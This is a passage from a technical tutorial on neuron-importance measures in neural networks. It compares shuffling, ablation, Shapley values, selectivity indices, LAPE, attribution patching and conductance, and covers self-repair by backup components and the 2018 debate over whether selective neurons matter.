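In a layer of 4,096 neurons, any 4,095 of the activations may be enough to identify the input, and therefore to determine the remaining activation. With a perfect predictor, every neuron in the layer would then score zero, as in the exact version of the activation difference, even if the network would fail without the layer.

Real predictors are imperfect, so the scores won't all be zero, but what they measure depends on the predictor. If a linear regression leaves 30% of a neuron's variance unexplained and a larger model leaves 2%, the first score includes information that the other neurons contain in a form a linear regression can't extract. Counting that information as specific to the neuron could be sensible if the next layer can't extract it from the other neurons either, so the analyst has to consider the next layer when choosing the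 predictor. The predictor also has to be tested on inputs it wasn't fitted to, because a linear regression on 4,095 other neurons can fit 4,000 inputs perfectly even if the neuron is unrelated to them.

The new activations can still be impossible. Many neurons output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. If the other neurons' activations imply that such a neuron must output zero on some input, its residual on that input is zero. But the shuffle may replace that residual with −0.8, taken from an input on which the neuron was active. Its new activation is then −0.8, which the neuron can never produce.

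Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show the same problem with two input variables that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Shuffling the residuals kept the new points closer to the data than an ordinary shuffle did, but some still fell outside that range. To fix this, they convert each variable's ranks to the values of a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals on that scale and convert back, which keeps every new value within the variable's observed range. They prove that the new data follow the original distribution if the Gaussian copula, a model of how the variables depend on each other, is correct. A neuron that is exactly zero on most inputs doesn't fit this model well, because thousands of inputs share the same rank.

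Conditioning also requires fitting a model for every neuron. A compromise is to condition only on the few neurons most strongly associated with the one of interest, much like Debeer and Strobl's threshold. This takes less compute and leaves more of the neuron's variation to shuffle, but allows more of the unnatural combinations that conditioning was meant to avoid.

### When later layers make up for the loss

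Redundancy can also extend across layers. When a neuron is disturbed, later layers may respond in a way that partly restores the output, which lowers the neuron's score. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. The effect also occurred in models trained without dropout, so dropout, a natural explanation, cannot be the only cause. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda studied this "self-repair" more systematically and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

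In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how much self-repair can hide the effect of removing components. On the indirect-object task described earlier, three attention heads in GPT-2 small help to write the correct name, whose logit exceeds that of the competing name by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added up.

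They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any score that examines one component at a time in the intact network. They therefore remove the main components first, then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each other component. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single removals. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the analyst has to know which components are being backed up.

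In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea of a backup that switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two "core" neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's signal in steps, from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to its value on the opposite statement, and measured the contributions of later neurons and similar single directions.

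If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the core's normal signal, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite signal. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components that the core could influence. It was negative for 52 of these, which makes them "counterweights" that oppose the core all the time. Weakening the core also weakens this existing opposition, and that looks like a repair.

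The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs were linked to words for truth and falsity. A straight line fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses well, but all five came from a single task. If these findings hold more widely, they affect how to interpret negative scores. A counterweight lowers the correct answer's margin in the intact network, so shuffling it would tend to improve performance and give it a negative score, even though it is part of a working balance.

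Other evidence also suggests that opposition between components is normal. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer in much of the network partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. This happens on ordinary text without any ablation, and the reversal grows with the strength of the previous layer's output. The next layer may therefore partly cancel a disturbance to one neuron. But GPT-2, the model with the best-documented backup heads, did not show this pattern, so this reversal can't explain all self-repair.

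Not every network recovers from every kind of damage. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in models for tabular data. The performance of one model, TabPFN(2.5), often recovered after disturbances to later layers but typically not after disturbances to early ones. Low scores are therefore harder to interpret in some layers than in others.

### Shuffling neurons as a group

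The direct remedy for redundancy is to shuffle overlapping neurons together, taking all their values from the same donor input. This gives the two copies their correct joint score of 2. It also keeps the combination of values within the group realistic, though that combination may not fit naturally with the rest of the layer.

The groups are hard to find. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, usually too many to test one by one. An analyst can first cluster neurons with similar activations, which would find the identical copies. Clustering wouldn't find the exclusive-or pair, whose activations are uncorrelated, but those neurons already have high individual scores. Clustering within a layer also misses backups in later layers. To find those, an analyst can follow Gong and colleagues and score the remaining neurons again while the main ones are disturbed.

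Hooker and Mentch also consider joint tests of pairs the most reliable check for this kind of overlap, although they recommend refitting the model afterwards. Joint tests require additional runs because a pair's joint importance can't be calculated from the separate scores.

### Shapley values

The other remedy is to average over many groups. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint result among the players who produced it. When neurons are removed one at a time, a neuron's Shapley value is the damage its removal adds, averaged over all possible removal orders. The values always add up to the damage from removing all the neurons.

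For two identical copies, the first removal costs 0.5 and the second costs another 1.5, so each copy gets the average of 1. The table compares this with the other scores, using shuffles in the same order as the method of removal:

| Score | Identical copies (weights 1 and 1) | Opposing copies (weights 2 and −1) | Exclusive-or pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shuffled alone | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 | 50 and 50 points |
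| Both shuffled together | 2 | 0.5 | 50 points |
| Each shuffled conditionally | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 points |
| Shapley values | 1 and 1 | 1 and −0.5 | 25 and 25 points |

No row of the table distinguishes all three cases. A neuron with a Shapley value of 1 might be one of two copies or an independent neuron with no substitute, although pruning one copy would do less damage than pruning the independent neuron. Comparing the individual scores with the joint score is more informative than using either alone, and the conditional scores distinguish neurons that oppose each other from neurons that cooperate.

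*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar et al., 2025) applies Shapley values to units of very different sizes. Its method, multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis, samples random orderings of the units instead of trying them all. For each unit in an ordering, it compares the output with and without that unit, given the units that come before it. Removing a unit means setting its output to zero or leaving it out of the calculation, so the results have the same problems as zero ablation.

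The smallest networks in the study recognised handwritten digits with a single hidden layer of 200 neurons. When training included a penalty on large weights, most of these neurons contributed almost nothing. Removing the 40 highest-ranked neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 did not reduce it. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 still left accuracy at 50%, because more neurons contributed. Importance was also measured separately for each digit. Under the stronger of two penalties, the few important neurons were hubs that contributed to many digits, so they were not specific despite their high importance.

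Dixit and colleagues then studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", which are large blocks of neurons. Only a few experts process each token. Experts in the first six layers contributed to all nine tasks in similar proportions. In later layers, the contributions were similar for tasks of the same kind, such as addition and subtraction, but quite different between arithmetic, language identification and factual recall. This matches the domain-level specificity that Han and colleagues found for single neurons.

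The experts also showed signs of redundancy. The model solved about 65% of a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts ranked lowest for their contribution to arithmetic lowered its accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single expert from the top of the ranking. Removing the top 40 lowered it to zero. The ranking separated essential experts from less important ones, but it was based on plain calculations. Some of the 70 may have helped with the wording of the problems, so the 14% loss doesn't necessarily mean that the arithmetic ranking was wrong.

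Shapley values also average a unit's effect over random orders, and when the unit's turn comes, half of the others are missing on average. A model that fails completely without 40 of its 256 experts probably works badly with 128 missing, so a large part of each Shapley value may reflect the unit's effect in a model that hardly functions. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that individual values can't show whether two units are redundant, and they plan to add an analysis of pairs.

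The calculation for Mixtral used 1,000 random orders and took just under nine days on one A100, a powerful graphics processor, even with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits. It required up to 256,000 runs of the test tasks, at about three seconds each. At that speed, removing each expert once would have taken about 13 minutes, and using 1,000 orders for a single layer of 4,096 neurons would take nearly five months.

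## How does it compare with measures based on activations and gradients?

Interventions are slow because each neuron needs its own runs of the network. Many researchers avoid this by scoring neurons without disturbing them. Some measures use only recorded activations, while others use gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change. Both kinds can score a whole layer in a few passes over the data. But they measure something different from shuffling, and can rank the same neurons very differently.

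### Measuring how a neuron responds

The simplest measure is a neuron's mean activation over the inputs:

$$\bar a_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_{ij}$$

Measuring a neuron's mean activation requires no labels, but it doesn't show which inputs activate the neuron, and the result depends on an arbitrary scale. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles its mean activation without changing the network's output.

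The class selectivity index compares classes, so it needs labels. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* defines it as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation across all the other classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same mean on every class) to 1 (active on one class only). Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change it, but adding a constant does. A neuron that is 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else has an index of 1. Adding 10 to its activation lowers the index to 0.05, even though the next layer's biases could cancel the offset exactly.

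Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ignore the size of the activation and count how often the neuron is active. For each language $k$, they find the share $p_k$ of tokens on which the activation is above zero. They then calculate the language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

$$\mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'_k\log p'_k,\qquad p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_l p_l}$$

This is the same calculation as the entropy of an importance profile, with activation rates in place of accuracy drops. A low value means the neuron is active mainly on one or two languages.

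Dividing by the sum discards the overall activation rate. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of four other languages has the same LAPE as one that is active on 0.6% and 0.05%. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that inactive neurons can trivially get a low entropy. To exclude rarely active neurons, Tang and colleagues take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and keep only those whose activation rate exceeds a threshold in at least one language. The threshold for the largest LLaMA-2 model was 51.5% of tokens.

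LAPE also depends on which languages the analyst includes, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out. A neuron active on both Spanish and Portuguese will look specific to Spanish if the data contains no Portuguese. The paper's alternative scores neurons for one language at a time, by how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high percentile of its overall distribution.

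LAPE remains in use, for example in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) adapted it to classes of sound and used two collections of recordings separately to identify class-specific neurons. The "train" neurons from one collection overlapped more with the other collection's "wind" neurons than with its "train" neurons, probably because recordings of trains often contain wind noise. A neuron can therefore be selective for a class without representing what the class is named after.

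Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class:

$$I(T_j;Y)=H(T_j)-H(T_j\mid Y)$$

Here $Y$ is the class and $T_j$ is the activation sorted into bins. The first term is the entropy of the activation, and the second is the entropy that remains once the class is known. Amjad and colleagues explain that the first term alone is not enough, because a neuron's activation can vary widely with a feature unrelated to the classes. They used only two bins, roughly "active" and "inactive", and found that using more bins had little effect on their ranking of neurons.

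They also propose a measure called Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which finds the class on which the neuron's activations differ most from its activations in general:

$$\max_y D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{T_j\mid Y=y}\,\|\,P_{T_j}\big)$$

These measures can disagree even about very simple neurons. The example in the table has ten equally common classes, five of them animals. The first neuron outputs 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else, and the second outputs 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else.

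| Measure | Dog neuron | Animal neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.38 |
| Entropy of activation rates (as in LAPE) | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Kullback-Leibler selectivity | 3.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |

The dog neuron is more selective by the first three measures, but the animal neuron reveals about twice as much about the class.

The last measure in this group compares the activation with the network's output $o_i$ instead of the label:

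$$r_j=\frac{\sum_i(a_{ij}-\bar a_j)(o_i-\bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_{ij}-\bar a_j)^2\,\sum_i(o_i-\bar o)^2}}$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. In *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) calculated its absolute value over 50 noisy copies of a single image. They describe it as an approximation of the neuron's influence on the output.

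### Why a response does not show that the network uses the neuron

Measures calculated only from activations and labels can't show whether the network uses a neuron, because that depends on the weights after the neuron, which don't affect its activations. If two networks are identical up to and including a certain layer and differ after it, every neuron in that layer has the same activations in both. Its mean activation, selectivity, LAPE and mutual information with the label are then also the same, even if one of the networks ignores the neuron completely.

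Correlation takes the output into account, but it has a similar problem. The two identical copies described earlier give the same outputs with weights of 2 and 0 as with weights of 1 and 1. The second copy therefore has the same correlation with the output in both cases, even though it has no effect on the output when its weight is 0.

A neuron can also strongly affect the output without being correlated with it. If $h_2=-h_1+e$, where $e$ is independent of $h_1$, then a readout that adds the two neurons outputs $e$, which is uncorrelated with $h_1$. Shuffling $h_1$ would still change the output, because $h_2$ would no longer cancel the shuffled values.

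Researchers who select neurons by their responses often then intervene on those neurons to test whether the network uses them. For example, Tang et al. and Kawamura et al. both set the selected neurons to zero and measured the effect on performance.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

A gradient measures how fast an output $F$, such as the dog logit, changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. A backward pass, which works from the output back towards the input, gives the gradient for every neuron at once. Multiplying it by the activation gives "activation times gradient":

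$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

This estimates how much the output would fall if the activation became zero, assuming that the gradient stays the same all the way. To estimate the effect of a shuffle instead, one replaces the activation with the difference between the donor's value and the neuron's own:

$$\hat\Delta_{ij}=\big(a_{\pi(i)j}-a_{ij}\big)\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

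Researchers call this estimate attribution patching. With a linear readout it is exact. Since the gradient doesn't depend on the donor, an analyst can also average the squared estimate over every possible donor without any further runs:

$$\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{ij}}\right)^{2}\Big[(a_{ij}-\bar a_j)^2+\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\Big]$$

In the linear case, the average of this over all inputs is $2w^2\mathrm{Var}(h)$, the expected shuffling score.

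Real readouts are not linear, so the estimate has an error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits this error into a main term and a remainder. For a single neuron whose activation changes by $\delta$, the main term is $\tfrac12\delta^2F''(a)$, where $F''$ is the curvature of the output. If $F=a^2$ and the activation goes from 1 to 0, the true change is −1 and the estimate is −2, so the main term, +1, is the whole error. The paper's reliability score is the size of the main term divided by the size of the estimate, which is 0.5 here. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

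Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Calculating the main error term takes one forward and two backward passes for each neuron, whereas the exact intervention needs only one forward pass for a single neuron and a single donor. But the same curvature applies to every donor, so the correction could save time when averaging over many donors.

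The errors can be large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates for the connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were about twice as large as those effects. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) focuses on false negatives, which are important components with estimates near zero. One cause is a gradient taken where the response is flat. Another is cancellation between a neuron's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01.

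Kramár and colleagues reduce the second problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This limits the cancellation but requires one extra backward pass per layer.

### Adding up gradients along a path

A single gradient understates a neuron's importance when the output is saturated, meaning that the neuron has already had its full effect and small changes in its activation no longer change the output. Conductance avoids this by adding up gradients along a path. It builds on integrated gradients, which measures how much each input variable contributes to an output. The analyst picks a baseline, such as a black image, and changes it step by step into the real image. At each step, the analyst multiplies the change in each pixel by the gradient for that pixel. The sum of these products over all steps is the pixel's contribution.

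Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define conductance as the part of this contribution that flows through a given hidden neuron:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them. The formula requires the gradient of each neuron with respect to each pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation did not scale well and limited one experiment to 100 images.

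Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that a simpler formula gives the same result. Adding up the effects of all the pixels on a neuron gives the total change in its activation, so the pixels drop out:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{da_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j^{(k)}}\Big(a_j^{(k)}-a_j^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

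With $K$ steps, the analyst only has to multiply each step's gradient by the change in activation since the previous step and add up the results.

An example adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues has a neuron $y=2x$ and an output $z=\min(y,1)$. (They print "max", but then the output wouldn't saturate.) As $x$ goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, $y$ goes from 0 to 2 and $z$ from 0 to 1. The gradient of $z$ with respect to $y$ is zero at the input, so activation times gradient is also zero. Conductance can be approximated in five steps, with $y$ at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two steps and 0 afterwards, so multiplying each gradient by the 0.4 change in $y$ and adding the results gives 0.8. Using more steps brings the sum closer to the exact conductance of 1.

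Activation times gradient can also be far too high. If the output is $\max(y-1,0)$ and the activation $y$ is 1.1, the output is only 0.1, but activation times gradient is 1.1. Conductance from a baseline of zero is 0.1. Internal influence averages the gradient along the path without multiplying by the change in activation, so it can have the wrong sign. If a neuron goes from 0 to −1 and the output falls by the same amount, internal influence is +1 and conductance is −1.

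The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline, a property Dhamdhere and colleagues call completeness. Completeness is useful when neurons are redundant. In a smooth version of the earlier majority vote, for example, each of the three identical neurons gets a third of the total.

### Three neurons on which the measures disagree

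Half of the images in this example show dogs and half show lorries. The output is a dog logit, which has one value on every dog and a lower value on every lorry. Three neurons behave as follows:

- The unused neuron is 2 on dogs and 0 on lorries, but its outgoing weight is zero. Other neurons supply the information about dogs.
- The constant neuron is 5 on every image, including the black baseline image, and has an outgoing weight of 2.
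- The saturated neuron is 2 on dogs and 0 on lorries. It adds nothing to the logit when its activation is below 0.5 and adds 1 when its activation is above 1.5, with a straight line in between.

For conductance, the unused and saturated neurons are 0 on the baseline image.

| Measure | Unused | Constant | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0 | 1 |
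| Entropy of activation rates | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mutual information with the label | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Correlation with the logit | 1 | Undefined | 1 |
| Activation times gradient, on a dog | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Conductance, on a dog | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in the logit at zero, on a dog | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Mean squared change after a shuffle | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The unused and saturated neurons have the same activations, so the response measures cannot distinguish them. Activation times gradient cannot either, because it is zero for both. Zero is correct for the unused neuron, but for the saturated neuron it means only that a slight change in activation would have no effect. Attribution patching has the same problem, because the gradient is zero on every image. Conductance, zeroing and shuffling all show that the network uses the saturated neuron.

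The constant neuron has the highest mean activation of the three. Zeroing counts its contribution and shuffling does not, as with the constant offsets discussed earlier. Activation times gradient also counts it here, while conductance does not.

Conductance depends on the baseline, though. If the saturated neuron had an activation of 2 on the black image, its conductance would be 0 on dogs and −1 on lorries. The neuron would then appear to matter only for lorries, although the network has not changed.

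### The case for measures without an intervention

Gradient measures take little compute and apply naturally to single inputs. A shuffle also changes the output on each image, but the size of the change depends on the donor, so it is informative only when averaged over many donors. Activation times gradient needs no donor, and conductance needs one fixed baseline. When Dhamdhere and colleagues applied conductance to individual photographs, they found one filter that highlighted glare and another that highlighted red areas, each important for images from several classes.

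Measures such as conductance also show whether a neuron pushed the output up or down, which a shuffling score based on squared changes does not. In a network that classified reviews as positive or negative, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most filters contributed to only one of the two classes.

The remaining advantage of an ordinary gradient is that it uses only activation patterns that the network produces on real inputs. Shuffling $a$ gave scores of 0.5 and 50.5 for the two readouts described earlier, $a+b$ and $a+b+10(a-b)^2$. The gradient for $a$ is 1 in both, so attribution patching gives 0.5 for each. Zhang and Wang's correction would raise the second estimate to 50.5, because it makes the estimate match the full effect of the intervention, including the part that comes from impossible combinations.

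This advantage and the failure on saturated neurons both arise because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the real activations. Conductance is a compromise, since every activation pattern on its path comes from running the network on an image, but most of those images are darkened versions that the network may never receive in use.

### How many passes each measure needs

The table compares how much computation each measure needs to score a layer of $m$ neurons. One pass means running the whole data set through the network once, although interventions only require rerunning the layers after the disturbed neuron. The last column is for a layer of 4,096 neurons, with 50 steps for conductance and 10 shuffles of each neuron.

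| Measure | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any response measure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation times gradient, or attribution patching | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conductance with $K$ steps | $K$ | $K$ | 100 |
| Zero or mean ablation | $m+1$ | 0 | 4,097 |
| Shuffling each neuron $R$ times | $Rm+1$ | 0 | 40,961 |

Conductance also needs one run on the baseline image. Kramár and colleagues count two forward passes for attribution patching, because the donor values come from a separate prompt. Shuffling needs no extra run to get donor values, because they come from examples already in the data.

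A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass through the same layers. If, as assumed earlier, a full forward pass takes one minute and the layer is halfway through the network, computing activation times gradient would take about 2 minutes and computing conductance about 100 minutes. Zeroing each neuron once would take 34 hours, compared with 14 days for shuffling.

The difference is even larger for a whole language model. Tang and colleagues calculated LAPE from 100 million tokens per language, but a single pass over those tokens scored all 2.29 million neurons of the largest LLaMA-2 model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion possible interventions on neurons for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, because they treat each neuron at each token separately.

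Shrikumar and colleagues measured running times on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Conductance took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, although they note that better batching would reduce these times. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from the baseline activation took 14 seconds. DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a baseline but uses special rules instead of many steps, took 15 seconds. However, it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

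Some methods fall between a single gradient and full conductance. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) averages the gradient over 10 values between the actual activation and zero. The number of passes still doesn't depend on how many features the analyst scores.

The advantage of gradients is slightly smaller than a count of passes suggests. A backward pass gives the gradient of one number per input, such as the correct class's logit. Finding how each neuron affects all 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier would take 1,000 backward passes, while one shuffled run gives all the logits. Gradients also can't estimate a fall in accuracy directly, because accuracy doesn't change until an answer flips. In the last hidden layer, gradients save little time because the effect of an intervention is easy to calculate from the weights.

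Combining the two approaches often makes sense. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by attribution patching, then check the highest-ranked ones with real interventions. They also intervene on random groups of the remaining components to look for important ones that the ranking missed.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses interventions to measure a small sample of neurons exactly, then adds the median error in their estimates to the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons. The correction relies on the fact that, on a single prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time only to check the largest estimates, which is a modest improvement.

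### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what the analyst wants to know, and each measure also involves a choice that can change the answer.

| Question | Measure | What else affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which classes or languages activate the neuron? | Class selectivity index, LAPE | The classes or languages in the comparison |
| How much does this neuron alone reveal about the class? | Mutual information | The bins |
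| Which neurons rise and fall with the output? | Correlation | The set of inputs |
| Would a slightly higher activation raise or lower the output? | Gradient | The input |
| How much did the neuron contribute to this particular output? | Conductance | The baseline |
| Does the network use what the neuron's variation reveals about the input? | Shuffling, mean ablation | The donors, or the inputs used for the mean |
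| What would happen if the neuron were switched off? | Zero ablation | Whether a bias replaces the neuron's average |

To measure specificity, the analyst needs an importance profile from one of the interventions in the last two rows, computed with the network's own readout rather than a separately fitted classifier like the one Nilsson and colleagues used.

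## Are the most selective neurons the ones the network needs?

Experiments since 2018 suggest that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to how much it contributes to overall accuracy. Selectivity is a better, though not reliable, guide to whether some class depends heavily on the neuron. Being able to identify important neurons by their selectivity would save a lot of work, because one pass over the data is enough to measure how selective every neuron is, while an importance profile for a whole layer can take days.

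Most of the experiments in this section set neurons to zero, one set single weights to zero, and one changed how the networks learned. None shuffled activations. The difference matters for this question in particular because zeroing, unlike shuffling, removes a neuron's constant offset, and a neuron that is active on every class may well have a large one. The table compares two hypothetical neurons that have the same outgoing weight $w$ in a linear readout, with ten equally common classes.

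| | Selective neuron | Unselective neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 on one class, 0 on the rest | Average of 5 on every class, standard deviation of 1 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared change after zeroing | $10w^2$ | $26w^2$ |
| Mean squared change after a shuffle | $18w^2$ | $2w^2$ |

Zeroing makes the unselective neuron look 2.6 times as important as the selective one, while shuffling makes it look one ninth as important. Real readouts are not linear, but replacing zeroing with shuffling could still change the correlation between selectivity and damage from negative to positive.

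Findings about a selective neuron's own class should carry over better. If a neuron is silent on nine of ten classes, shuffling its activations sets it to zero on 90% of the images of the tenth class, which is nearly what zero ablation does.

### The dispute of 2018

Researchers had often picked out neurons in image classifiers and language models that responded to one recognisable thing, such as the sentiment of a text. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* tested whether networks depend on such neurons more than on others. It used a small network with two hidden layers for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. Each experiment set one unit to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. The paper then compared this rise with the unit's class selectivity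 index.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Removing many of the highly selective units did almost no damage. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information with the class was little better than selectivity at predicting damage, although it seemed to have some relationship with damage in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

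The paper also suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network. Part of the argument rests on batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it had units that were less selective, and they also kept their accuracy better as units were removed. This is weak evidence against selectivity, since batch normalisation changes much else about how a network learns.

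Networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 data, the five that generalised worst also lost accuracy faster than the five that generalised best. These results show that networks which generalise well tend to depend less on any one unit, but they don't separate selective units from unselective ones.

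If selective units are no more important than others, there is less reason to study them. Zhou and colleagues defended studying them later the same year, using the unit removals behind the earlier bed and waterfall examples. They agreed that selective units are no more important for overall accuracy. In the three convolutional layers they plotted for one of their place networks, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, and removing the more selective units tended to lower it less.

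The order reversed for the class that suffered most from each removal. In that class, removing more selective units caused larger drops. The classes affected by a removal usually shared a visible feature, even when they had little else in common. Removing the waterfall unit also hurt performance on fountains and hot springs, and a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mattered for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

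Zhou and colleagues tested whether removing a unit harms its worst-affected class more than removing other directions in the layer's activations does. They rotated the activations at random, so that each new direction mixed many units, and removed these directions one at a time. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit did, so the class-specific information is to some extent concentrated in individual units rather than spread evenly over all directions.

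They also removed units in groups, for each class repeatedly removing whichever remaining unit reduced that class's accuracy the most. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. If the search and the measurement use the same images, chance inflates these figures a little, but it could hardly produce drops this large.

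Finally, they tested whether a unit's response is enough to predict which class will be worst affected. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks and applied it to the units of two others. Given a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, the classifier predicted the worst-affected class correctly for 38.1% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity is therefore informative, but the prediction was still wrong for most units. Measures based on the output or on labelled visual concepts were at most 0.6 percentage points more accurate.

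### How both findings can be true

When every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the per-class drops. Suppose a network has 100 classes and four units with the following effects.

| Selectivity | Where the damage falls | Largest drop in a class | Drop in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 points on 1 class | 40 points | 0.4 points |
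| 0.6 | 20 points on 5 classes | 20 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.3 | 8 points on 25 classes | 8 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.1 | 3 points on all 100 classes | 3 points | 3.0 points |

Among these four units, the largest class drop always increases with selectivity, and the overall drop always decreases. An analyst with correct measurements would therefore conclude that selective units matter most if they looked only at the worst-affected class, and least if they looked only at overall accuracy.

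*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found both specific and general units in one small network, such as units 19 and 12 in the earlier table. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* concluded that activation, selectivity and the damage from removal are each insufficient alone to establish a neuron's importance for the task.

Averaging over classes explains the ImageNet result best, because failing completely on one class out of 1,000 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. It explains much less for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. Removing a unit that one of those classes depends on could lower accuracy by up to 10 points, which an experimenter would easily notice. The selective units whose removal did almost no damage to the digit network must therefore have been dispensable even for their own class, probably because other units carried the same information.

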